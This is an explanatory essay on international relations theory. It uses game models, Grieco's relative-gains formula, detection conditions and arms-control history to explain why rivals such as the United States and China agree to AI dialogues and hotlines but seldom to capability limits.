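# Why Rivals Agree to Talk but Seldom to Limit Their Power: Relative Gains, Verification Costs and Distrust

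## What do rivals usually agree to, and what do they leave alone?

Arms control is military cooperation between potential enemies, and it ranges from telephone lines between capitals to bans on whole classes of missile. Rival states often agree to talk, warn each other and share information, but they seldom agree to limit what they can build. In the latest case, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence and to open a communication channel for serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, and China's state news agency Xinhua, in its bulletin *Urgent* (2026), both reported these two measures. Neither government accepted a limit on the AI it may build.

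### Two kinds of agreement

A rival here is a state that another state sees as a competitor and a likely enemy. *Dataset on Confidence-Building Measures* (Bernauer, Brugger and colleagues, 2010) lists 125 rivalries that were active in or after 1939. The list comes from the political scientist William Thompson, who used historical documents to identify rivals by how governments saw each other rather than by how often they had fought. It can therefore include states that deeply mistrusted each other but never fought.

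Rivals deal with one another under anarchy, which in international relations means the lack of any authority above states to enforce their promises, rather than disorder. While a company that breaks a contract can end up in court, a state that breaks a treaty faces only the other party's response, and only if that party finds out.

A capability limit is an agreed ceiling or ban on what a state may build, own, test or train. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In 1992 India and Pakistan jointly renounced chemical weapons.

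A communication and transparency measure is an agreement to talk, notify or share information that leaves each side's capabilities as they are. American and Soviet naval ships often shadowed and sometimes struck each other, so in 1972 the two governments agreed on rules for encounters at sea, promised to warn of dangerous manoeuvres and arranged regular meetings to review incidents. The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 let member states fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory.

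Whether an agreement limits a state's power depends on what the state still owns after carrying it out. The 1972 agreement did not require the Soviet navy to give up any ships, whereas the Soviet Union had eliminated its missiles covered by the INF Treaty by the middle of 1991.

A limit is also much harder to negotiate than a hotline, which rivals can set up without first settling how to verify compliance or whether the other side intends to cooperate. *Enemies in Agreement* (Vaynman 2026), a study of how adversaries design arms control, describes a meeting on 10 September 1987, three months before the INF Treaty was signed, at which Ronald Reagan's senior advisers brought him a list of unresolved points. The first was how to ensure Soviet compliance, and the advisers were arguing over whether the new leaders in Moscow really intended to cooperate.

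Agreements of both kinds can end. During Donald Trump's first term, Washington left both the INF Treaty and the Open Skies Treaty, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023).

For AI, a capability limit could restrict a model's training compute (the number of calculations used to train it), what the model can do (such as break into computer systems without human help), or how a state may use it. A limit on use is the loosest of the three, because a state that promises to keep a model out of its nuclear command, for example, still has the model.

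### How rare limits are

Vaynman counts about 225 formal arms control agreements, bilateral and multilateral, since the earliest identifiable one in 1713. That is roughly seven per decade worldwide, so they are only somewhat more frequent than wars between states.

Rivals of similar strength must have freely accepted a good deal fewer than 225 limits on their capabilities, because Vaynman's catalogue also includes other kinds of agreement. She follows the strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, who in 1961 defined arms control as measures meant to make war less likely, less violent if it comes, and less costly to prepare for. Her catalogue therefore includes weapons bans such as the Biological Weapons Convention, but also demilitarised zones, treaties that ended wars, notifications of military activity and hotlines. It also includes terms that victors imposed on the defeated, such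 as the Treaty of Versailles, which limited the German army to 100,000 men after the First World War and which Germany had no real choice about signing. The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty counts too, although many of its members are on good terms with one another. Vaynman treats such states as potential adversaries because an ally can later become an enemy.

Rivals' agreements to talk include "confidence-building measures", which Bernauer and colleagues define as formal agreements that reduce the potential for military surprise. They found 303 among their 125 rivalries between 1945 and 2006. Of these, 187 were treaties between two states, or about one and a half per rivalry.

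The collection of 303 agreements over sixty years and the collection of 225 over three centuries overlap too much to show that rivals agree to talk far more often than they agree to limits. The 303 include real limits, such as the treaty that capped tanks and other heavy weapons in Europe at the end of the Cold War. They also include alliances such as NATO, and an American and West German air defence programme of 1989, because the collection keeps following pairs of states after their rivalry has ended.

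Nor does the way Bernauer and colleagues rank the measures separate the two kinds. They use a scale of five steps, according to how much a government commits itself by signing:

1. a single exchange of information, such as a declaration of peaceful intentions;
2. a single act of restraint, such as renouncing a class of weapons;
3. regular exchanges of information;
4. lasting restraints with verification, meaning some way of finding out whether the other side complies;
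5. joint defence or foreign policy.

Bernauer and colleagues rank agreements by their expected effects, and the ranking mixes agreements to talk with agreements to limit weapons. India and Pakistan's renunciation of chemical weapons is on the second level, below the American and Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, because an unchecked promise demands less of a government than a years-long arrangement that gives the other side repeated chances to retaliate. The Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines, shares the third level with the naval agreement. The ranking is a judgement that Bernauer and colleagues present as an assumption, but it is a useful reminder that an unverified ban may restrain a rival less than a channel that both sides keep using.

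The evidence that limits are rare is therefore stronger than the evidence that talks are frequent, and the contrast between them rests more on the history of particular rivalries than on any single statistic. There is also some evidence that limits between the strongest rivals break down more easily. *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* (Lippert, 2024) compared agreements on non-nuclear forces and found that ceilings on national forces were more likely to fail when the parties were rival great powers. Agreements between such powers were also more likely to fail when they gave no role to an outside body.

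Arms limits are rare, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states could gain a great deal from them. The world spent about 2.2% of its output on its militaries in 2016, and much of that spending cancels out. If two states each build a thousand missiles, the balance between them may be much the same as if each had stopped at a hundred, but each has paid for nine hundred more. In principle, they could have negotiated that balance and kept the money. Scholars have long asked why states fight wars when a settlement would save the wealth that war destroys. Coe and Vaynman find arming more puzzling than war, because war is rare and arming happens everywhere.

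Not everyone accepts that rivals can both gain from restraint. Vaynman describes a school of thought in which states always put their security first and see military advantage or very strong defences as the only reliable ways to get it. On that view, an arms control treaty only records what powerful states already meant to do, and rivals who fail to agree have not missed a deal that would have helped both. Vaynman leaves that dispute aside and assumes that both sides can gain from restraint. Most theorists who study the obstacles to limits make the same assumption. Two simple games show how rivals could agree that restraint is better and still fail to achieve it.

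### Two games

Suppose two states must each decide whether to build a new weapon or hold back, and neither can see what the other is doing until it is too late to respond. Each state's payoff is a number that stands for how good the result is for that state. The exact numbers are arbitrary because the argument depends on the order in which a state ranks the four possible results.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does best by building alone, which is worth 5 because it gains an advantage over its rival. Mutual restraint is worth 3, because neither side is ahead and both save money. Mutual building is worth 1, because the balance is the same but both sides have spent much more. Restraint while the rival builds is worth 0, because it leaves the state exposed. Ranking this outcome last fits Vaynman's observation that the danger of wrongly expecting restraint from a rival can outweigh the cost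 of arming.

The stag hunt takes its name from a story in Rousseau about hunters who can bring down a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, while any one of them could leave and catch a hare. Here mutual restraint is worth 4 to a government, building alone 3, mutual building 1 and restraint alone 0. A government might rank the outcomes this way if it has no aggressive aims toward its rival, because it would gain little from an advantage it does not mean to use and would still have to pay for the weapons.

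| Game | If the rival holds back | If the rival builds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Holding back pays 3, building pays 5 | Holding back pays 0, building pays 1 | Building pays more in both cases, so both states build |
| Stag hunt | Holding back pays 4, building pays 3 | Holding back pays 0, building pays 1 | Doing what the rival does pays more, so both hold back or both build |

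In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by building arms whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, building yields 5 and holding back yields 3. If the rival builds, building yields 1 and holding back yields 0. The same is true for the rival, so both build and each gets 1, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both held back. Promising beforehand to hold back doesn't change this, because a state that believes its rival's promise gains 2 by building, while one that expects its rival to build gains only 1.

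In the stag hunt, each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A state that is confident its rival will hold back does the same, since 4 is better than 3, and once both are holding back neither has a reason to change course. But mutual building is just as stable. A state that expects its rival to build gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back, so it builds, which confirms the rival's fears. Two governments that both sincerely want restraint can therefore end up building simply because they doubt each other. Coe and Vaynman trace this idea to earlier work on the security dilemma, in which states with no real conflict of interest still arm because each fears that the other wants to overturn the existing order and would cheat on a limit.

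The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma differ only in how a state ranks two results, but they call for different remedies. In the stag hunt, states need only reassurance to hold back. In the prisoner's dilemma, reassurance doesn't help, and restraint is possible only if something, such as the certainty of a damaging response, lowers the payoff for building alone below 3. A government rarely knows which ranking its rival holds, so it may have to decide on a treaty while thinking the rival could be either kind of state. Vaynman's account of when agreements happen starts from that uncertainty.

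Neither game applies to a hotline. A state that signs a hotline agreement can go on building weapons or holding back as before, so it runs no risk of being the only one to show restraint, and it has little to gain by breaking the agreement. Measures that share more information can be riskier, since an aircraft on an observation flight may photograph things the host would rather hide, but they still let the host keep its weapons.

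Limits require actual restraint, and rivals face three obstacles to agreeing on them. First, a state may reject a limit that would leave it better off because its rival would gain more. The table leaves out this worry about relative gains, since each state there looks only at its own payoff. Second, a state may expect to do better by secretly breaking the limit while its rival keeps it, or it may distrust its rival enough to think the rival will cheat. Third, verification may be too burdensome, above all when inspections good enough to prove compliance would also reveal secrets that the inspectors could exploit. Coe and Vaynman consider this problem the main impediment to arms control.

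## Why does it matter which side gains more?

Realists, who explain world politics mainly by the way anarchy makes states compete for security, think governments consider their rival's gains as well as their own. Kenneth Waltz gave the classic reason in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He wrote that states that feel insecure have to ask "Who will gain more?" and not just whether both will gain. If two states split a gain two to one, the one with the larger share may use it to carry out a policy "intended to damage or destroy the other".

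Waltz's argument holds even if neither state has bad intentions now. Neither can know what the other will want in ten years, and no authority will protect the one that falls behind. Today's partner may become an enemy, and it would still have the wealth or know-how it gained from cooperating.

The political scientist Joseph Grieco built this into a general argument in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). He was answering scholars such as Robert Keohane and Robert Axelrod, who accepted that states live under anarchy but saw cheating as the main obstacle to cooperation. They thought repeated dealings and international institutions could often overcome it. Grieco replied that even if two states fully kept an agreement, one could still regret signing it because the other had grown stronger faster. A state may therefore turn down a deal that would benefit it greatly if it expects its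 partner to benefit more.

Grieco calls states "defensive positionalists", meaning that every state watches its position relative to others, mainly for fear of falling behind. Some states also want to get ahead, but in Grieco's view only that fear is common to all of them.

### Grieco's formula

Grieco put the idea into a formula for how much an outcome is worth to a state:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and k is the state's sensitivity to the gap between them. If k is zero, the state cares only about its own payoff. The higher k is, the more the state minds doing worse than its partner and values doing better. Grieco thought that k is always above zero, even between allies. He compared it to the number in Lewis Richardson's model of arms races that measures how strongly a state believes it must match its rival's new weapons.

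Suppose two states each have a payoff of 3, and a deal would raise one state's payoff to 4 and the other's to 6. For the state that gets 4, the deal is worth 4 − k(6 − 4), or 4 − 2k, where k is the weight it puts on the gap. Refusing leaves it with 3, since there is no gap now. It accepts if k is 0.2, which makes the deal worth 3.6, but refuses if k exceeds 0.5. The other state accepts whatever its own k is, because the gap is in its favour.

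A state has to compare a deal with the status quo, and Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, objected that Grieco had left this comparison out. A state facing certain destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more from it. The rival may also already be ahead. If the state in the example has 1 and its rival has 3, a deal that gives them 4 and 6 leaves the gap at 2, and the state accepts at any value of k. A government that is losing an arms race may therefore welcome terms that a government level with its rival would refuse. Lieshout also showed that the formula can be more favourable to cooperation than Grieco's own statements. A state that gets 25 from a deal while its partner gets 60 should refuse under Grieco's verbal rule, but with k at 0.7 the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, which is above zero, so the state should accept.

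The formula has a larger effect on the stag hunt, whose original payoffs are in the k = 0 column below. When both states do the same thing, their payoffs are equal, so k has no effect. The payoff for building alone becomes 3 − k(0 − 3), or 3 + 3k, and the payoff for restraint alone becomes −3k.

| Outcome for one state | k = 0 | k = 0.2 | k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds while the rival holds back | 3 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
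| Both hold back | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Both build | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Holds back while the rival builds | 0 | −0.6 | −1.5 |
| How sure it must be that the rival will hold back | 50% | 80% | No level is enough |

Once k exceeds 1/3, building alone is worth more than mutual restraint, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Reassurance, which could have saved the agreement at lower values of k, no longer helps. But concern for relative gains makes agreement harder well before k reaches 1/3. A state with no such concern holds back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same, while a state with k at only 0.2 needs to be 80% sure.

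The game changes only because the formula rewards a state for being ahead, which raises the value of building alone. That reward fits poorly with Grieco's own description of states as "defensive positionalists," which implies that they merely fear falling behind. If states have only that fear, building alone stays at 3, restraint alone still drops to −3k, and the game remains a stag hunt however large k is. A state with k at 1 must still be 80% sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. Restraint is therefore difficult but possible between two governments that fear each other but want no advantage.

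### When states can ignore the gap

Grieco's opponents mostly accepted that states care about relative gains, but disputed when they do. Grieco reports that Charles Lipson expected this concern only in security matters, and Keohane only where states compete for something like status. Both sides of the debate expected it to arise over arms limits between rivals.

Duncan Snidal argued in 1991, using a formal model, that concern about relative gains seriously impedes cooperation between two states but fades as more states join the competition. A simple extension of Grieco's formula, in which a state compares itself with the average of its rivals, shows why. Suppose the same deal pays one state 4 and its partner 6, while a third state takes no part and stays at 3. The first state's rivals then average 4.5, so it values the deal at 4 − 0.5k and refuses only if k is above 2. With two outsiders,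 the rivals' average falls to 4, the gap disappears, and the state accepts at any k. Refusing would stop its partner from pulling ahead, but the state would also give up its own lead over the outsiders.

This reasoning holds only if the outsiders are serious rivals, since gaining on a small, harmless state is no reassurance. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, argues that Snidal's result rests on two unstated and inaccurate assumptions. Even if the result is right, it offers little reassurance about the United States and the Soviet Union, each of which had only one rival of its own size.

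Grieco and his critics had argued about what states want. In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), Robert Powell instead kept states' preferences fixed and varied the constraints they face. The states in his model care only about how well they do themselves, but they worry about relative gains when a richer rival could use its gains to attack them without losing too much itself.

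For example, suppose two states each have 3 units of wealth, and a deal would raise one to 4 and the other to 6. Suppose also that a state 50 percent richer than its rival can win a war outright and seize everything the loser has. After the deal, the richer state could fight and take all 10, minus the cost of the war. If war costs 2, it would end up with 8 instead of the 6 it would have in peace, so it would attack. The poorer state expects this and refuses the deal, because it would end up with nothing. If war costs 5, the richer state would end up with only 5, so it prefers peace, and the poorer state can safely accept the deal and have 4.

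The poorer state wants the same thing in both cases, but it acts as though k were high in one and zero in the other. The richer state also loses when the deal fails, because it stays at 3 instead of reaching 6. It would gladly promise not to attack, but no one can enforce that promise.

Powell's argument is more useful than a fixed k for explaining arms control, because it identifies what would make states care more or less about relative gains. It implies that two states with secure nuclear arsenals, for which war would be ruinous, should care little about who gains more from trade. Arms limits are harder to agree on because they concern the weapons that make war ruinous. A treaty that let one side build much better missile defences, for example, would make war less destructive for that side. Unequal terms could then matter even to states that normally have no reason to compare their gains.

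Grieco answered both critics in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, an exchange among the three scholars (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993). Grieco accused Snidal of choosing assumptions that avoided the realist argument, and said that Powell's model was constructive but left out other reasons why states care about relative gains. Snidal responded with a further proof that this concern fades as the number of states grows, even without the assumptions Grieco disliked. Powell defended the value of trying different assumptions about what states want and what constrains them. Both Powell and Snidal also said that their work drew on realism as well as on its rival. By then the three were arguing mainly about when, rather than whether, relative gains matter.

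The blog essay *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2025) argues that the whole dispute was badly framed. It follows Powell in treating concern about relative gains as a result of the security environment, which a theory must explain rather than assume. It also takes up R. Harrison Wagner's argument that when states bargain over something divisible, such as territory, a larger share for one side means a smaller share for the other, so every gain is relative. The benefits of settling the matter are separate.

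That distinction fits arms limits well. In the earlier example, two states that stop at a hundred missiles instead of a thousand both benefit from the savings, but any improvement in one side's military position is a loss for the other. Rivals can therefore agree about the savings and still deadlock over the military balance.

### Can better terms solve the problem?

If a deal fails because one side would get 4 and the other 6, the obvious solution is to change the terms. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out that a treaty on arms, trade or the environment can always be written in many ways. States therefore have to bargain over the terms before they can enforce them. A game with only two choices, "cooperate" and "defect", leaves out this bargaining.

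With Grieco's formula and the example's numbers, relative gains narrow the range of possible agreements but never eliminate it. The deal creates a total of 10, which the two states could divide differently. With k at 0, each state accepts any share above the 3 it already has. It needs at least 4 when k is 0.5, about 4.3 when k is 1, and 4.6 when k is 2. The required share stays below 5 however sensitive the states are to relative gains, so both always prefer an even split to no deal.

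Grieco's own examples fit this. Studies that Grieco cites trace the breakdown of Europe's attempt at monetary union between 1972 and 1976 to fears in Britain, France, Ireland and Italy that West Germany was gaining too much. Governments then designed its successor, the European Monetary System, to balance gains and losses better, and special subsidies helped to attract Italy and Ireland. Norway became interested in a Nordic economic union partly because Sweden offered most of the money for a development bank that would support Norwegian industry. Negotiators can also balance gains in arms agreements by setting unequal ceilings, as the naval powers did in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922.

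Still, the freedom to change the terms gives states more to argue over. Each side has reason to hide the least it would accept and to hold out for more. Fearon shows that bargaining gets harder when states expect an agreement to last. A long future makes a deal easier to enforce, since cheating today would forfeit many years of benefits, but it also makes good terms worth waiting for. He suggests that such hard bargaining may explain the early Cold War arms competition better than theories that focus only on enforcement.

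Relative gains can prevent a deal altogether only if something stops the two sides from evening out the gains. Lake and Wan (2025) trace the bargaining approach to war back to conditions that Ronald Coase set out in 1960. People can bargain their way to an efficient result if they have a legal framework that settles who is liable for what, perfect information and no transaction costs. Rival states have none of these. But the lack of a world government is too general to explain a particular failure, and Fearon makes the same complaint about theories of why states fight in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. An explanation has to name the obstacle, and any of three can prevent an even split.

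Suppose a cap on a new weapon would be worth 10 in total, but nobody can tell in advance which side will get 7 and which 3. Each can expect 5 on average, well above the 3 it has now. A state that fears falling behind but places no value on being ahead counts the good result as 7 and the bad one as 3 − 4k, where k is the weight it gives to each unit by which it trails. Its average is then 5 − 2k, so it refuses once k exceeds 1, even though the gamble is fair to both sides. The two could agree that the winner will compensate the loser later, but by then the winner will be stronger and have little reason to do so.

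Some gains cannot be divided. In a paper on bargaining over things that affect future power, Fearon describes two states separated by a mountain range or river. Controlling land on the far side may bring a sudden jump in military advantage, so no small concession is possible. The state that gets across cannot credibly promise to stop there, and when power is already unbalanced, the result can be war. The side that gets an indivisible gain can often compensate its rival with something else, but this works badly when the gain would let that side take the compensation back.

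A deal that splits gains evenly today can still leave one side far ahead if its gains grow faster. Suppose each side gains 1 now, but one side's gain grows by 20% a year and the other's by 5%. After ten years they have about 6.2 and 1.6. Liu and Wen (2021), in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, model this problem in trade. When open trade would shift power quickly, the declining state may be tempted to start a trade war before it falls too far behind. Moderate trade barriers make such a war less attractive, so the two states may keep them to preserve the peace, even though the barriers cost them both money. Liu and Wen apply the model to trade between the United States and China since the 1970s. AI could raise the same problem more sharply if it speeds up its own development.

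New military technology often presents all three obstacles at once, because nobody yet knows what it can do, an early lead may be decisive, and the leader can build on it. Older, better understood weapons are easier to trade off against each other, so relative gains are more likely to affect the terms of a limit than to prevent one.

### What experiments show

Most of the experimental evidence on whether people care who gains more comes from asking Americans about trade. David Rousseau asked students at four universities and members of the public in Virginia about a trade agreement that would bring small gains to the United States and major gains to one other country, chosen at random for each respondent from Russia, China, Japan and Canada. People were more willing to support the agreement when the partner was Russia or Canada than when it was China or Japan. The gap in gains was the same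 each time, so the difference came from who the partner was. Support was higher for a deal with Russia than for one with Japan, an American ally, which suggests that respondents were thinking more about economic competition than war. Rousseau (2002), in *Motivations for Choice*, likewise reports that the weight people give to relative gains varies with their beliefs, their opponent and the situation.

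Richard Herrmann, Philip Tetlock and Matthew Diascro gave Americans twelve trade scenarios that varied in how the gains were divided, whether the partner was an ally or an enemy, and whether it was rich or poor. Support for restricting trade was highest when the United States lost ground to a partner that was both rich and hostile.

In an experiment with a national sample, Diana Mutz and Eunji Kim (2017) held American job gains constant and varied whether the partner country gained or lost jobs. The sample as a whole supported the policy as long as it benefited American workers, whether the partner gained or lost jobs. But respondents who saw trade as a contest over a fixed number of jobs, or who strongly preferred some groups to dominate others, were more opposed to a deal that also helped the partner.

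In *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*, Yeung and Quek (2022) suspected that people's dislike of seeing a rival get ahead and their dislike of harming foreigners had cancelled each other out in an earlier study. To separate the two motives, they surveyed 1,733 Americans online in August 2018, during the US-China trade war. Some respondents read that removing import limits would benefit people in both countries, and half of this group also read that the foreigners would gain significantly more. Everyone then rated the policy from 0 to 6. The added sentence lowered support by 0.71 points when the partner was China. When the partner was an unnamed "Country X", support fell by 0.29 points, which could plausibly be due to chance.

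Other respondents read about new import limits that would help Americans and hurt the other country. Some also learned that the foreigners' losses would be much larger than the American gains. This information lowered support by 0.57 points for China and 0.80 for Country X, though it should have raised support among people who valued being ahead. When respondents explained their answers, more of them mentioned not wanting to hurt others. The responses seem to fit Grieco's description of states that fear falling behind more closely than they fit the formula, in which a wider lead is always better.

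Grieco's formula also ignores the ratio between payoffs. It subtracts one payoff from the other, so it treats a gap between 4 and 6 the same as a gap between 104 and 106, though people apparently do not. *Behavioural Decision Theory and the Gains Debate in International Politics* (Mulford and Berejikian, 2002) reports two laboratory experiments with the prisoner's dilemma in which the ratio between payoffs affected people's willingness to cooperate as much as the absolute difference did.

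These experiments make it hard to argue that people care only about their own side's gains. They are weaker evidence about arms control, because respondents judged trade deals or abstract games and were not responsible for a country's safety. Officials who negotiate over missiles may well be more sensitive to a gap between the two sides' gains, but we cannot infer from these experiments how much more.

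### Why a hotline is different

In Grieco's formula, even the small gains from a hotline can raise concern about relative gains, because a state's decision depends on the ratio between the two sides' gains, not their size. If a hotline raised one state's payoff from 3 to 3.1 and its rival's from 3 to 3.2, the first state would refuse once k exceeded 1, just as it would if the gains were ten times larger.

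A hotline's main benefit is a lower risk of a war that neither side wants, and neither can have that benefit without the other. If an accidental war would be equally disastrous for both, the gains are nearly equal and k has almost no effect. The benefit is also hard to convert into power, because avoiding an accidental war makes a country safer but does not give it a missile, a factory or a technical lead that it could later use against its rival. In the example based on Powell's model, a state had to be 1.5 times as rich as its rival before it could gain from war, so a lead of 3.2 to 3.1 is far too small.

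## Why would a state break a limit that serves it?

A limit that two rivals agree is fair, and that benefits both, can still collapse because either could gain even more by building in secret while the other holds back. Each side is deterred only by knowing that it will have to deal with the other again.

*Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) explains how repeated dealings can give a state reason to keep a limit. A state that plays the prisoner's dilemma once should build arms whether or not its rival does, but a state that faces the same choice every year has to consider how its rival will respond the next year. Oye draws on Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), which argued for Tit-for-Tat, a strategy in which a state copies its rival's last move. When both sides follow it, each knows that if it builds today, the other will build tomorrow.

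This works only if the rivals expect to keep dealing with each other, if one round does little to change the next, and if leaders care about later rounds. Oye thinks military budgets fit these conditions fairly well, because one year's spending seldom changes the choice a government faces the year after. A surprise attack does not fit them, since it may leave the victim unable to respond. Each side must also be able to detect cheating, because otherwise its threat to respond in kind loses force.

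### How good must detection be?

A cheater weighs a gain now against a possible loss later. In a given year, a state gets T if it secretly builds while its rival holds back, R if both hold back, and P if both build. The weight d measures how much the next year matters, so if d is 0.9, a payoff of 1 next year counts as 0.9 today. The chance that the rival discovers the cheating by the end of the year is q. Assume that a rival who discovers it abandons the limit and builds from then on, a harsh response that game theorists call the grim strategy.

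A year of cheating brings an extra T − R. With probability q, it also costs R − P in every later year. Seen from today, those later years have a combined weight of d + d² + d³ and so on, which adds up to d / (1 − d). Cheating does not pay if the gain is no larger than the expected loss:

T − R ≤ q(R − P)d / (1 − d)

Rearranging this gives the lowest chance of detection at which the limit holds:

q ≥ (T − R)(1 − d) / ((R − P)d)

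A state that cheats for a year without being caught faces the same calculation the next year, so a plan to cheat for several years leads to the same condition.

With d at 0.9, the later years have a combined weight of 9. If R is 3 and P is 1, as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a cheater that is discovered loses 2 × 9, or 18. When T is 5, cheating gains 2, so a 2 in 18 chance of discovery, or 0.11, is enough to deter it. When T is 13, the chance must be 0.56, and when T is 21, discovery must be certain. Above 21, no yearly inspection deters cheating, because by the end of the year the cheater has gained more than its rival can take away afterwards.

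Faster detection can help in such cases. In Fearon's model of enforcement, a state always discovers its rival's breach, but only after a delay. The table applies that condition to the same payoffs and shows how long discovery and response could take before cheating became worthwhile.

| Payoff for cheating (T) | Chance of detection needed each year | Longest safe delay if detection is certain |
|---|---|---|
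| 5 | 0.11 | 6.6 years |
| 13 | 0.56 | 1.7 years |
| 21 | 1 | 1 year |
| 41 | No chance is enough | About 6 months |

Fearon notes that if states could detect and respond to cheating instantly, there would be no enforcement problem. The bottom row matters most for technologies in which a lead of a few months may be valuable, as it may be in AI.

A government's patience matters as much as its temptation to cheat. If it gives next year only half the weight of this one, the later years have a combined weight of 1, and it loses only 2 if caught cheating. Even with T at 5, only certain detection will deter it. A leader who expects to lose office or go to war soon may therefore cheat under inspections that would restrain a more patient leader.

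The condition leaves out the honest side's losses while its rival cheats. The cheater does not bear those losses, so they do not affect whether it gains by cheating. But they matter a great deal to a government deciding whether to risk agreeing to the limit.

### What happens after discovery

Inspectors can only report a breach, and deterrence depends on what their government does next. The strategist Fred Iklé wrote about this problem in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?" *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom 1996) uses the Washington Naval Treaty as an example. The treaty let navies convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but two American conversions came closer to 36,000. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20 percent over its announced size. According to the historian Robert Kaufman, the United States failed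 to detect most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics held it back from responding to those it knew about or suspected.

The q in the condition must therefore be the chance that a rival both discovers cheating and acts on it. If inspectors would catch a cheat 80 percent of the time but their government would respond in only half of those cases, q is 0.4, which is too low to deter a state whose T is 13.

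Downs and colleagues were arguing against what they call the managerial school, a group of scholars that includes Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes. These scholars observe that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement. They blame most breaches on vague terms, limited capacity or changed circumstances, and prefer consultation to punishment. They also argue that a high chance of discovery by itself deters deliberate cheating, because it lowers the expected benefit.

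That last argument holds when a state gains nothing until it has finished cheating. A secret missile base that the other side finds half-built gives its owner no advantage, so T is barely above R. The argument fails when the state benefits before the other side discovers the cheating.

The managerial school's own favourite example, oil pollution at sea, suggests that monitoring and punishment work best together. From 1954 to 1978, governments tried to limit the oil that tankers discharged, with little success. They then began requiring tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which inspectors can see in port. Ports could also detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect even though the tanks were expensive. Great powers cannot be punished this way, but the change of rule is still instructive because governments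 replaced a limit they could hardly monitor with a requirement they could check.

Threatening a harsh response has a drawback when the evidence is unclear. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, treat imperfect observation of a rival's actions as a cause of conflict separate from doubts about what the rival wants. Suppose that inspectors wrongly report a breach by an honest state in 5 percent of years, and that the rival then abandons the limit for good. With T at 13, the extended detection condition requires the chance of catching a real cheat to rise from 0.56 to 0.86. The required chance rises because honest behaviour no longer protects a state from punishment, and the limit is worth less if it will probably collapse anyway. A milder response would do less damage after a false alarm, but it would also deter less.

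Treaty terms can also produce false alarms. Oye points out that the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about what counted as breaking the terms of détente, the easing of tensions in the 1970s, so each could think it was keeping its word while the other saw a violation.

### Why states choose shallow limits

The temptation to cheat depends partly on how low the limit is. Hiding 100 missiles matters little if each side may openly keep 900. If each may keep only 100, hiding another 100 gives the cheater twice as many as its rival, and under a total ban the cheater has the only missiles.

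Downs and colleagues define the depth of cooperation as how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two states each charge tariffs of 100 percent unless they agree on a cut, and as the cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefits of the agreement. To enforce a cut of 5 percent, each state must threaten to return to high tariffs for two periods. Longer punishments can support deeper cuts, but even the threat of permanent high tariffs cannot support a cut of more than 37.19 percent. The figures are specific to the model, and only the finding that deeper cuts are harder to enforce carries over to weapons.

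States that cannot or will not punish violations severely can still cooperate by choosing terms that no one is strongly tempted to break. High compliance may therefore be weak evidence about whether enforcement matters. Downs and colleagues compare treaties to school orchestras, which may make few mistakes because they chose easy music.

The first limits on American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, negotiated in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), fit this account. The interim agreement froze the number of land-based launchers at what the two sides already had or were building, and it let both add submarine missiles. SALT II required real cuts in launchers and bombers, but it allowed the number of land-based missiles with several independently aimed warheads to grow by 40 percent between signing and 1985, and total nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. The arms control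 scholar Jozef Goldblat found a "remarkable compatibility" between those limits and what each side had planned to build.

Later treaties are harder to explain this way. The INF Treaty eliminated whole classes of missile. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) cut the delivery vehicles it covered by about 30 percent and warheads by 40 percent. Neither treaty provided for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the cuts look deep only compared with what the old Soviet system would have built, and that system was disappearing. This may be right, but it is hard to test because nobody can observe what an unchanged Soviet Union would have built.

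The treaties may also have had more enforcement than their texts suggest. In the model, each side punishes cheating by returning to its old behaviour. Each superpower could always start building again without a treaty clause allowing it.

### What a long future does to bargaining

Patience makes a limit easier to keep but, as Fearon argued, harder to agree on. In his model, each of two states first holds out for the version of the agreement it prefers. Once one gives in, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under those terms.

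In one of Fearon's examples, getting the better deal is worth 20 percent more than conceding, and leaders discount the future by 10 percent a year. In the least efficient outcome, the two sides wait an average of one year for an agreement and have about a 63 percent chance of settling within that year. If leaders discount the future by only 5 percent, the average wait doubles to two years. But when T is 13, this greater patience also lowers the chance of detection needed to sustain the limit from 0.56 to about 0.26.

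Two governments can therefore reach a stalemate over terms even when both intend to comply and neither suspects the other of cheating.

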